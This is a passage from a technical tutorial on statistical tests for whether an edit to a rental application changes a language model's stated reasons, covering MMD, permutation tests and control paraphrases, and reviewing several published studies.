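Four cells contribute 15²/45 = 5 each and the other two contribute nothing, so χ² is 20. For a table of this shape, chance alone would produce a value at least that large about five times in 100,000. With 20 explanations on each side in the same proportions, χ² would be 4 and the p-value 0.14.

The chi-squared p-value is an approximation that works poorly when expected counts are small (a common rule of thumb is below 5). Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation, which makes it suitable for checking whether a particular factor has appeared as a reason. Suppose that none of 50 explanations cited the employer before the edit and 5 of 50 did after it. If the edit had no effect, those five explanations could fall anywhere among the 100 with equal probability. The probability that all five fall on the "after" side is

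(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.028

Doubling this, to allow for an equally extreme result in the opposite direction, gives a p-value of 0.056. The chi-squared approximation gives 0.022. Only the approximate p-value falls below the usual 5% threshold for reporting a new reason.

A p-value does not indicate how large a change is. For that, the investigator can report the total variation distance, where p_i is the share of reason i before the edit and q_i its share after:

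TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

In the rental example the distance is 0.3, which means at least 30 of every 100 explanations would have to give a different reason for the "before" shares to match the "after" shares. Sampling noise inflates the estimate, because random differences in either direction count as positive. With 50 explanations on each side and no real change, the estimated distance would average about 0.10.

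The chi-squared table requires each explanation to fall in exactly one column, so it does not suit explanations that give several reasons. One solution is to make a separate two-by-two table for each reason, with "cites it" and "does not cite it" as the columns. Testing several reasons raises the chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with five reasons each p-value has to be below 0.01 instead of 0.05.

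Count tests also need categories that recur, so the labelling has to come first. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tried two count tests on unlabelled text. They compared texts from a company's service with texts from a published language model to find out whether the company was running that model unaltered. The tests treated every distinct text as its own category. Their power fell sharply once the texts were longer than about five tokens, because long texts rarely occur twice.

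### Comparing similarity within and across the two sets

An investigator without a list of reasons can use a measure of similarity between two texts, which statisticians call a kernel and write as k(x, y). Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares three averages of this similarity: between two "before" explanations, between two "after" explanations, and between one of each. If the edit had no effect, all three are equal. In its squared form, the measure is

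MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Here X and X′ are two independent explanations from before the edit, Y and Y′ are two from after it, and E stands for the average over the distribution.

The simplest kernel equals 1 if two explanations give the same reason and 0 if they don't, so each average is a probability of agreement. In the rental example, two "before" explanations agree with probability 0.46, as do two "after" explanations, while a "before" and an "after" explanation agree with probability 0.37. Squared MMD is 0.46 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.18.

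The same number follows directly from the reason shares. The three averages are Σ p_i², Σ q_i² and Σ p_i q_i, so

MMD² = Σ p_i² + Σ q_i² − 2 Σ p_i q_i = Σ (p_i − q_i)²

Squared MMD with this kernel is the sum of the squared differences in reason shares, here 0.3² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.18. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this identity to check which model a company is really serving, by offering a model several software tools that would do the same job and recording which one it picks. Because of this identity, an investigator in principle loses nothing by having a judge compare every pair of explanations instead of labelling each one. In practice, the judge's errors shrink squared MMD by the same factor as any gap in agreement.

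When explanations can give several reasons and the kernel counts the reasons two explanations have in common, squared MMD is again the sum of squared differences in reason shares, even if the shares add up to more than 1. However, this squared MMD doesn't detect changes in which reasons appear together if each reason's share stays the same. Suppose half of the explanations cite both income and job history and half cite neither, and after an edit half cite only income and half cite only job history. Each reason's share is 0.5 before and after the edit, so squared MMD is 0.

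To estimate squared MMD from samples, one averages over the pairs in each set and across the sets. Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), in *MMD-Flagger*, a method for detecting false statements by models, give a version that also works for sets of unequal size. With explanations x_1 to x_n from before the edit and y_1 to y_m from after it, the estimate is

Σ k(x_i, x_i′) / (n(n − 1)) + Σ k(y_j, y_j′) / (m(m − 1)) − 2 Σ k(x_i, y_j) / (nm)

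The first two sums leave out pairs of a text with itself, so the estimate averages 0 when nothing has changed, though it can be negative in a given sample. *DistDNA* (2026), a method for recognising models by their sampled responses, keeps these self-pairs. Each counts as a perfect match, which raises the estimate. With the rental shares and 50 explanations on each side, the estimate would then average about 0.02 even if nothing had changed.

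Energy distance uses distances d(x, y) in place of similarities:

Energy distance = 2 E d(X, Y) − E d(X, X′) − E d(Y, Y′)

The energy distance measures how much farther apart explanations are across the edit than within each side. If the distance between two explanations is 0 when they give the same reason and 1 when they give different reasons, the rental example gives 2 × 0.63 − 0.54 − 0.54 = 0.18, the same as before. The energy distance equals the kernel-based measure whenever the distance between two explanations is 1 minus their kernel value. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) runs an energy test on embeddings of a small model's free-text responses to pairs of queries. It draws 100 responses per query, computes a p-value, and repeats this 1,000 times, which shows how much the p-value varies between samples.

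With embeddings, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ d²), where d is the distance between the two embeddings and γ sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. Only near-copies count as similar if γ is very large, and everything does if it is very small. A common compromise is to set γ from the median distance between pairs. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which compares a neural network's internal responses to clean and altered inputs, sets γ to 1 over the squared median, so two items at the median distance have a similarity of 0.37. The median should be computed from the pooled set, so that it does not depend on which explanations came from before the edit and which from after.

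Cosine similarity is a weak kernel for this purpose. If all the vectors have length 1, squared MMD with cosine similarity is the squared distance between the average "before" embedding and the average "after" embedding. Suppose every explanation blends income and job history before the edit, but afterward half cite only income and half cite only job history. If the embedding of a blend lies midway between the other two, the averages are the same, so the test misses a change that a Gaussian kernel would detect.

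### The permutation test, line by line

An estimate of 0.05 might be a real change or noise, depending on the sample size and the kernel. The permutation test settles this by measuring the noise in the explanations themselves:

1. Pool all the explanations, say 50 from before the edit and 50 from after it, and compute the similarity of every pair.
2. Compute the statistic, such as squared MMD, with the true "before" and "after" labels.
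3. Shuffle the 100 labels at random among the explanations.
4. Recompute the statistic with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say B = 999, and count how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the true one.
6. Compute the p-value as (1 + count) / (1 + B).

If the edit had no effect, the labels are arbitrary, and the true labelling is no more likely than any shuffled one to give a large statistic. Its statistic will rank among the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Adding 1 in the last step counts the true labelling as one of the shuffles, so the p-value is never 0.

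For example, suppose three "before" explanations all cite income and three "after" explanations all cite job history. There are 20 ways to label three of the six explanations "before", and only two of them separate the reasons completely, so the exact p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With this statistic, three explanations on each side can never reach the 5% threshold, however clear the change. With four on each side, the same pattern gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

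The similarities need computing only once, since a shuffle changes the labels and not the texts. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* keeps them fixed through 1,000 shuffles. When a language model judges similarity, comparing every pair among 100 explanations takes 4,950 calls, and the shuffles add none. Gao and colleagues also describe drawing many fresh pairs of sets from the original model to see how large the statistic gets. This alternative may have more power, but it needs many more samples.

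Including self-pairs in squared MMD doesn't change the p-value if both sets are the same size and the kernel gives every text the same similarity to itself. The total similarity in the pool is fixed, so a shuffle that raises similarity within the sets lowers it across them by the same amount. Squared MMD therefore ranks the shuffles by average similarity across the sets, with or without self-pairs.

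An investigator who tests several applications together should shuffle labels only within each application, as Wang and colleagues do with their tasks. Otherwise, a shuffled "before" set might contain mostly explanations of one application, and differences between applications would obscure the effect of the edit.

The permutation test's p-value is also valid with an imperfect judge, provided the judge worked without knowing which side each explanation came from. For example, the p-value is still valid when the judge's verdicts are not transitive, although such verdicts do not meet the mathematical definition of a kernel and squared MMD computed from them could be negative even with unlimited samples.

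### Why the labels of texts, and not the scores, need shuffling

The test should shuffle the explanations rather than their similarity scores, because each explanation contributes to many scores. With 50 explanations on each side, there are 1,225 scores between "before" explanations and 2,500 scores across the edit. If one "before" explanation gives an unusual reason, 49 scores within the set and 50 across the edit all drop together. Shuffling the scores treats them as separate observations, which makes the noise look much smaller than it is.

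Suppose a test shuffles scores to compare agreement within the "before" set with agreement across the two sets. With the rental shares, a perfect judge and no edit, this test at the 5% level would wrongly report a change in roughly 38% of cases with 50 explanations per side, and in about 65% with 200 per side. The error rate grows with the sample because the number of scores rises with the square of the number of explanations, while the number of independent texts rises only in proportion.

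Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) made this mistake in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*. They assumed that similarity scores were interchangeable and permuted the sets of scores. Their 2025 paper points out that the scores are correlated and corrects the mistake by shuffling the texts instead.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

In the 2025 paper, Rauba and colleagues call their method distribution-based perturbation analysis. It needs no access to a model's internals, and it can test any change to the input or to the model.

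The method starts with k outputs for the original input and k for the edited one, and forms two collections of similarity scores. P₀ contains the similarity of every pair of original outputs, which gives a baseline for how much outputs vary from resampling alone. P₁ contains the similarity of every original output to every edited one. In most of their experiments, Rauba and colleagues measure similarity as the cosine between embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002 model. They prefer these scores to the embeddings themselves because embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and contain much information irrelevant to how much the outputs have changed.

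The next step measures how much P₀ and P₁ differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ KL(P₀, M) + ½ KL(P₁, M)

M is the average of the two distributions, and KL(P, M) = Σ P log(P/M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly M describes P. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum, 0.69 with natural logarithms. It responds to any difference between the distributions of scores, in spread as well as average. Cosines seldom repeat exactly, so in practice one has to sort them into intervals first, and the choice of intervals affects the result.

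Finally, a permutation test gives the p-value. Each shuffle splits the pooled outputs into two random halves and recomputes P₀, P₁ and the divergence from them. The divergence with the true labels is the effect size. In the rental example with a perfect same-or-different judge, P₀ has 46% agreement and P₁ has 37%, and the divergence is only 0.004, even though the edit swapped the two main reasons. The divergence is hard to interpret without the shuffled values for comparison.

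In their main demonstration, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then asked again with an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front. Four roles were medical, and they expected these to leave the answers alone. The other four were a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for an AI conference. The table shows how many roles in each group changed the answers significantly at the 5% level:

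| Model | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |

The two large models and Llama-3.1-8B follow the expected pattern, though even for these models the test detected no effect of some other roles, such as the child and the robot for GPT-4. The remaining models don't follow the pattern, and Gemma-2-9B shows the reverse. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, and the results have other possible explanations. If a model's answers already vary a lot, a test can detect a role's effect only when it is large, which might explain the results for Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt. A significant result for a medical role may also reflect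 a real change, since a model told to act as a nurse may well phrase its advice differently.

The results also depend on the embedding model. In a comparison of four models, ada-002 led to significant results for three of the eight roles, none of them medical, while each of the other three models led to significant results for all eight. Rauba and colleagues correctly emphasise that the ranking of the roles stayed broadly the same, with the child and the comedian having the largest effects under the other three models. However, the robot had a smaller effect than the doctor under two of those three, and an investigator who reports only p-values would reach opposite conclusions about the medical roles depending on the embedding model.

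Changing the measure of difference had a similar effect. Two of the eight roles were significant with Jensen–Shannon divergence, three with either Euclidean or Wasserstein distance, and all eight with each of three versions of energy distance. But the energy distances varied widely in size. The version based on cosine similarity gave 0.01 for each medical role, 0.11 for the comedian and 0.14 for the child. A sensitive test may detect a trivial shift in almost any comparison, so the effect size is often more informative than the p-value.

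Longer prompts made detection harder. When Rauba and colleagues varied prompt length from 100 to 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect at 800 or 900. A full rental application could easily be that long.

### A blind spot when the reasons narrow

P₀ covers pairs of original outputs and P₁ covers mixed pairs. The method never uses the similarities between edited outputs, and this creates a blind spot. (The calculation that follows is original here and does not come from Rauba and colleagues.)

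Suppose a model cites income in half of its explanations and job history in the other half, but always cites income after an edit. With a perfect same-or-different judge, two original explanations agree with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. An original explanation and an edited one also agree with probability 0.5, because they agree only when the original cites income. P₀ and P₁ are therefore identical and the divergence between them is 0, even though job history has disappeared as a reason. Squared MMD also includes the agreement between edited explanations, which is 1, so it equals 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

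More samples do not solve the problem. The divergence is never exactly 0 in a finite sample, and by a rough calculation a permutation test on it would detect this change about a fifth of the time with either 50 or 5,000 explanations. A permutation test on squared MMD would detect it almost every time with 50 on each side.

The same thing happens whenever the original reasons have equal shares and the edit redistributes them in any way without adding a new reason. With r reasons at 1/r each, two original explanations agree with probability r × (1/r)² = 1/r. An edited explanation gives one of the same reasons, and whichever it gives, an original explanation matches it with probability 1/r. Unequal shares are not safe either. The divergence is 0 whenever

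Σ p_i² = Σ p_i q_i

and some large changes satisfy this condition, including one that starts from the rental shares:

| Change in reason shares | Agreement within original | Agreement across | Agreement within edited | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 → 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ → 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 → 0.72, 0, 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

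In the last row, job history falls from 30% of the explanations to none. The total variation distance is 0.3, the same as for the swap of income and job history.

With real embeddings, the blind spot is only partial because the scores take many values. If explanations about income resemble one another more closely than explanations about job history do, P₀ and P₁ will differ somewhat after the edit. But that difference depends on how similarly the explanations happen to be worded, so a large change in reasons may still produce a small divergence.

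Including the similarities within the edited set fixes this. The simplest way is to replace the divergence with squared MMD or energy distance, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. An investigator who wants to keep the divergence can run the test a second time with the inputs swapped, and halve the threshold to allow for two tests. If the model goes from always citing income to citing it half the time, agreement is 1 within the original set and 0.5 between the two sets, which is easy to detect. With a perfect judge, the divergence can be 0 in both directions only if all three agreement rates are equal. Squared MMD is then also 0, so each reason has the same share in both sets.

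### How Model Equality Testing chose its kernel

Squared MMD avoids this blind spot but still depends on the kernel. Gao and colleagues compared several kernels that work directly on text. The one-hot kernel is 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts the token sequences that two texts share. Both are universal, which means that squared MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. With enough samples they therefore detect any difference, but with few samples they can have little power. For example, if no text occurs twice, the one-hot kernel is 0 for every pair of separate texts, so the test cannot detect a difference.

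Gao and colleagues therefore also tried a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, which is related to the Hamming distance. This kernel is not universal, because a test using it compares only how often each token occurs at each position. The test misses any change in which tokens occur together if those frequencies stay the same.

Models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens each time at temperature 1. The altered versions of the models ran at lower numerical precision, which is cheaper to run, or added a hidden statistical watermark to the text. With an average of 10 samples per passage, the test using the Hamming kernel had a median power of 77.4%, the highest of all the tests. Its false alarm rate was between 4% and 7%, close to the intended 5%. It did poorly against models at 16-bit precision, the mildest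 alteration. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as different from the published models.

A kernel that seems better suited to language can still have low power. Gao and colleagues tried one based on the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Unlike the Hamming distance, it changes little when an extra word at the start shifts all the others. For Llama-3 8B, the Levenshtein kernel's power was between 0.14 and 0.16 against three alterations, compared with 0.79 to 1.00 for the Hamming kernel. This is probably due largely to its formula, exp(−distance), which falls so fast that two texts 10 edits apart have a similarity of 0.00005, so only near-copies count as similar.

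The test used 10 samples per passage, but it pooled 25 passages, which gave 250 samples on each side, and the alterations affected the model's text on all 25. An edit to one rental application has to be detected from explanations of that application alone, so the test does not show that 10 explanations would be enough.

The Hamming kernel would also be a poor choice for explanations. "The applicant's income is too low" and "The applicant's job is too new" give different reasons but have the same word in four of six positions. "Her income is too low" gives the same reason as the first but has no word in the same position. The kernel suits an audit of commercial services because any change in the text matters there.

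### Style, length or reasons

Gao and colleagues note that the choice of kernel determines what an MMD test means as well as how powerful it is. An experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates this. They added a hidden instruction to the prompts of five small models, ranging from a single space to a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. The models stayed the same, so every detected difference was a false alarm for someone checking which model a company serves. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the Hamming test raised 10 false alarms, an MMD test on embeddings raised three and the test on tool choices raised one. A single space triggered the Hamming test for three of the five models.

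The Hamming test was statistically correct here, since the hidden instructions had changed the distribution of text, but it detects changes that do not matter for this purpose. Its sensitivity gave it no advantage in the main comparison, where both it and the test on tool choices distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. The evidence is limited, because each test used its own prompts and five models is a small sample. The same problem applies to explanations, though, because a kernel that responds to every token will react to almost any edit, including a harmless rewording.

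Other tests are designed to detect differences in style. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, look for signs that a provider has replaced a model. They score generated reviews, news stories and tweets on features such as emotional tone, variety of vocabulary and a measure of analytic writing that rises with the use of articles and prepositions. For each feature, they apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. They found that these simple features could distinguish language models. These tests would be nearly useless on their own for detecting a changed reason, since "Her income is too low" and "Her tenure is too short" would get almost the same scores.

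The table shows what three kinds of test would detect after different edits, given enough samples and a perfect judge:

| After the edit | Exact wording | Number of words | Reason labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Earnings" replaces "income" | yes | no | no |
| Every explanation ends with an apology | yes | yes | no |
| Job history replaces income, in sentences of the same length | yes | no | yes |

All three edits would probably change the embeddings, each by an amount that depends on the embedding model. A significant difference in embeddings therefore does not by itself show that a reason has changed.

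Length can also affect reason labels. If an edit leads the model to write three sentences instead of one, the explanations will tend to list more reasons, and several reason shares will rise at once. The shares have changed, but the model may only be listing more of the same reasons. To distinguish this from a change of emphasis, the investigator can compare the number of reasons per explanation before and after the edit, then repeat the test on the first reason in each explanation.

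For a claim about reasons, the main test should use reason labels or a same-reason judge. A test on embeddings is a useful addition because it does not depend on the list of reasons. If it detects a difference and the label test does not, the investigator should read some of the explanations, since the cause could be style or a reason missing from the list. The investigator must choose the main test before anyone sees the results. Five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time, and trying several kernels and reporting the smallest p-value carries a similar risk.

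## Separating the effect of the edit from the effect of any rewording

With enough explanations, a two-sample test will find a difference after almost any edit, probably even an extra comma in the rental application. A significant result therefore shows that the two inputs produce different explanations, but not that the employer caused the difference. To show that, the investigator has to compare the employer edit with control edits.

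*Testing for LLM response differences* gives an example of how much a small change in wording can affect answers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was asked in two wordings whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. Out of 168,700 yes-or-no answers to each wording, about 87.0% were yes for one and 94.8% for the other. According to the paper's main text, the wordings differ only in "RA Fisher" and "R.A. Fisher". But in the caption of the figure that reports these rates, "Was he great?" also becomes "Was he a great man?" If the caption is right, the wordings differ in more than punctuation, and "a great man" arguably concerns Fisher's character as well as his work. Either way, with that many answers, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points would have been statistically significant.

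### A null hypothesis that allows many wordings

The usual null hypothesis is that the edited question has the same yes-probability as the original. *Testing for LLM response differences* replaces it with a composite null hypothesis, which allows a whole set of values:

H₀: p′ ∈ P₀

Here p′ is the yes-probability of the edited question, and P₀ contains the yes-probabilities of all wordings that the user considers equivalent to the original. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the method samples m equivalent wordings, collects r answers to each, and estimates a yes-rate p̂_j for each wording j. It then computes the distance from the edited question's rate p̂′ to the nearest of them:

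T = min |p̂_j − p̂′|

The test rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold ε. An edit counts as a real change only if no control wording gives a similar rate.

The test needs enough control wordings to cover the range of harmless variation. Suppose their true rates spread evenly over 20 percentage points and ε is 5 points. In the worst case, a harmless edit has a rate at one end of that range, and a random control wording has a 0.25 probability of falling within 5 points of it. The probability that none of 11 control wordings does so is 0.75¹¹, or 0.04, while with 10 it is 0.06. Keeping the false alarm rate to 5% therefore requires at least 11 wordings, even if the investigator knows each wording's rate exactly. If the rates are estimated, using more wordings also increases the risk of missing a real change, since one of the estimates may land near p̂′ by chance, so each wording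 needs more answers.

In the Fisher experiment, the control wordings varied his title and the spelling of his name, and switched between "was a" and "worked as a" and between "statistician" and "biostatistician". The test rarely reported a change when only periods were added. It could detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with more answers, a change to "geneticist". Collecting the answers took about 20 million prompts, 100 hours on one graphics processor and $200. The theory guarantees a false alarm rate of 10% only with about two million answers or more, though the bounds behind that figure are loose. The result also depends on the user's list of control wordings. Someone who thinks that a biostatistician is not just a statistician would use a different list and might reach a different conclusion.

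### What free text adds

The theory covers only yes-or-no answers. When the paper applied an energy test to free-text answers about why Fisher was a great statistician, the two added periods produced a significant difference too often. That test compared only two wordings at a time, without a composite null hypothesis. The paper suggests that its approach would extend to free text if a known family of distributions could describe the embedded answers, and that otherwise a radically different approach would be needed.

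A few control wordings can cover the range of yes-rates, because a yes-rate is a single number. Covering the range of reason shares takes more wordings, because several shares can vary at once. Suppose two shares vary independently, each over 20 percentage points, and a control wording is close only if both of its shares are within 5 points. In the worst case, the chance that a random wording is close falls from 1/4 with one share to 1/16 with two, and the investigator needs 47 wordings instead of 11 for a 95% chance of at least one close wording. The method would also have to measure the distance between whole distributions instead of the difference between two rates, with a threshold that allows for noise in estimating that distance.

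An investigator can avoid much of this problem by choosing one reason in advance, such as low income, and recording whether each explanation cites it. The existing theory for yes-or-no outcomes then applies if the labels are accurate. However, the test misses any change that doesn't affect the share of explanations that cite low income.

### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase of the same size

Control edits can overturn findings that seem obvious without them. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave language models 919 medical exam questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, leaving out questions for which gender is clinically relevant. They swapped every gendered term in each description. Separately, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one random sentence, changing about as many tokens as the swap did. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed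 its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), so the changes after the swap are not good evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, but the difference was significant (p = 0.04).

Yang and colleagues argue that nobody can change only the patient's gender in a text. Every edit also changes particular words, with their own frequencies and associations, so it bundles the factor of interest with incidental changes in wording. Their procedure estimates how much the incidental part could do by itself:

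1. Measure what proportion of the tokens the target edit changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original and change the same proportion, to within 0.5 percentage points.
3. For each input, measure how far the model's answer probabilities move after the target edit and how far they move after the paraphrase.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first, and use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above 0.

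Some measures, such as the proportion of changed answers, give only one number for the whole dataset. For these, Yang and colleagues repeatedly resample the inputs with replacement and check how often the measure is no higher for the target edit than for the paraphrase. If an edit can go in either direction, such as male to female or female to male, they also use a regression to estimate which way it shifts the answer.

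Larger paraphrases have larger effects. On a question about whether a patient could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a model's answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing an edit with a much larger paraphrase, such as a one-word edit with a complete rewording, would therefore understate the edit's effect, and comparing it with a much smaller paraphrase would overstate it.

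Yang and colleagues used their procedure to recheck four findings about bias or sensitivity:

| Earlier finding | Models in the recheck | Result against paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's gender and style of writing affect medical triage (MedPerturb) | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 5 of 120 tests significant, all for emotional language on the 8B model |
| Race and gender affect pain treatment (Q-Pain) | GPT-2 Large | 5 of 28 comparisons significant, but in 4 of them a paraphrase also had a significant effect |
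| Age, race and gender affect societal decisions (DiscrimEval) | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0 of 14 contrasts significant |
| Models associate professors with men and nurses with women (Bias-in-Bios) | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Significant |

In the triage study, Yang and colleagues also tested each edit against the resampling baseline. The edit's effect exceeded that baseline in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but it exceeded the effect of a paraphrase in only 2 of those 14. The paraphrase test uses a different statistic and is more demanding, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop. Still, a difference that exceeds resampling noise is weak evidence that a particular factor matters.

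Null results in this framework are easy to overread. The triage study had 100 patient descriptions and DiscrimEval 70 scenarios, so moderate effects could go undetected. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which makes the target edit's task harder. For edits that changed over 20% of the tokens, the procedure often failed to produce a large enough paraphrase, with 153 of 196 falling short. That makes null results more convincing, since the target edit had a weaker competitor, but it casts some doubt on the significant result for emotional language. (Yang and colleagues think the mismatch is too small in most cases to explain that result.)

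A more serious limitation is that most of these tests measure how far answers move but not in which direction. In the occupation data, a gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more of Qwen3-32B's answers than a paraphrase did, but swapping a biography to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a shift the regression detected easily. In Young and Matthews's triage study, the effect of gender on DeepSeek-V3.1 likewise showed in the direction of the differences, not in their number. In DiscrimEval, changing a person's race from White to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of a favorable decision by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues tested only whether such shifts were larger than those from paraphrases. If the paraphrases raised the log-odds about as often as they lowered them, a test of direction might have found an effect.

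The most powerful measures in *Compared to What?* require the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. Free-text explanations have no such set, and many commercial models do not reveal probabilities. An investigator can instead sample explanations for all three versions of the input, then use squared MMD on the reason labels to measure how far the explanations for the edited and paraphrased versions are from those for the original.

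### Why each wording counts as one observation

Yang and colleagues used many inputs, with one paraphrase of each. An investigator with a single rental application needs several wordings of it, and has to decide what counts as an independent observation. Ten wordings with 20 explanations each do not give 200 independent observations.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show how badly a similar assumption can fail. They studied surveys in which language models simulate shoppers, such as a 59-year-old professor with a high income. Each simulated shopper read a customer's message about buying sneakers or boots, in several wordings, and said whether the product appealed to it too. To measure false alarms, Helm and Priebe split 50 wordings of the sneaker message into two groups and compared the groups as if they described different products. They used two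 standard paired tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, both of which treat each shopper as an independent observation. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, these tests found a difference more than 80% of the time in the worst settings. In a separate set of results for 50 shoppers, the sign test's rate was between 31% and 72% for nine models. (The tenth always said yes.)

The tests fail because a wording tends to push all the simulated shoppers in the same direction. If one group happens to contain more of the appealing wordings, most shoppers prefer that group, and the test counts their shared reaction as dozens of independent opinions. Adding more shoppers makes this worse. Explanations sampled from one version of the rental application have the same problem, because they all share any effect of its phrasing.

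Helm and Priebe solve this with a permutation test on wordings instead of individual answers. For each wording j, the investigator averages the answers to each message and computes the difference d_j between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences. If the two messages have the same effect, each d_j is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the flipped mean is at least as far from 0 as the real one. With 50 shoppers, the test had false alarm rates between 2% and 8%.

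In the sneaker experiment, the two groups contained different sentences, so the effects of wording did not cancel. If the two versions of the rental application in each pair have the same wording apart from the employer, any effect that the wording has on both versions cancels out of d_j. The differences d_j still vary with how strongly the edit acts in different wordings, but the sign-flip test allows for that.

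Repeats cannot reduce this variation, but more wordings can. Let σ be the standard deviation of the edit's true effect across wordings, and let p and q be a reason's share before and after the edit. With M wordings and R explanations of each version, the variance of the estimated average effect is roughly

σ²/M + (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (MR)

Increasing R shrinks only the second term, whereas increasing M shrinks both. Suppose that the employer edit lowers the income share from 0.6 to 0.3 on average, that σ is 0.1, and that the investigator can afford 200 explanations before the edit and 200 after it:

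| Wordings | Explanations per wording, on each side | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.052 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.048 |

An investigator who uses one wording and ignores the variation between wordings would calculate a standard error of 0.047, less than half the correct value.

Helm and Priebe's results for sneakers and boots agree. When 50 simulated shoppers each answered each message 100 times, 20 wordings with five repeats gave their test a power of 0.67 for Ministral 8B, compared with 0.16 for five wordings with 20 repeats. For Qwen3 32B, the figures were 0.90 and 0.29. With five wordings, increasing the repeats from five to 20 made almost no difference.

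Part of this advantage probably has a simpler cause, which is that an exact test with five wordings cannot reach the 5% threshold, however large the effect. Five differences allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. The observed pattern and its mirror image always give means equally far from 0, so the exact p-value is at least 2/32, or 0.0625. Helm and Priebe report some rejections with five wordings, presumably because they estimate the p-value from random flips and the estimate can fall below 0.05 by chance. With six wordings the smallest p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, so the test needs at least six. With so few wordings, going through all the patterns is better than sampling them.

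### How hard it is to match a control edit

Using more wordings does not help if the target edit differs from the control edits in some way besides the factor of interest. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, took considerable care to match the edits and reports how they still differed. His study concerns changes in a model's choice, not in its explanation, but studies of explanations need the same kind of control.

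Rastogi asked six open models questions with several candidate answers, each described in a short profile. The model chose one candidate and said what was missing from the profile of another it had rejected, such as the date of a film director's death. He then added a sentence with the missing kind of fact to that profile and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead. He also added each of the two sentences to the profile of a third candidate that the model had not mentioned, to test whether it matters which profile is edited.

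In a run with three models and four candidates per question, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Only the relevant sentence had this effect on 25 questions, and only the irrelevant one did on seven. The odds ratio was 3.57, with a p-value of 0.02 after correction for 12 tests. With six candidates, the odds ratio was 2.13 and not significant after correction.

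The strongest result came from the placement of an irrelevant sentence, not from the missing fact. In the run with six candidates, the same sentence moved the choice to the edited candidate more often when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than when it was in the third candidate's (36 questions against nine, corrected p = 0.0008). A control edit in an unimportant part of the text could therefore make a target edit in an important part look meaningful.

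The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in several unintended ways:

- **Fluency.** Their average log-probability differed by between 1.1 and 1.2 per token, so a typical token was about three times as probable in one as in the other. Among the third of the questions where fluency was most similar, the odds ratio of 3.57 fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.
- **Added names.** Among the sentences he could reconstruct, 28.0% of the relevant ones mentioned another candidate, compared with 4.3% of the irrelevant ones. The effect grew when he left out the questions with such mentions, so they do not seem to explain it.
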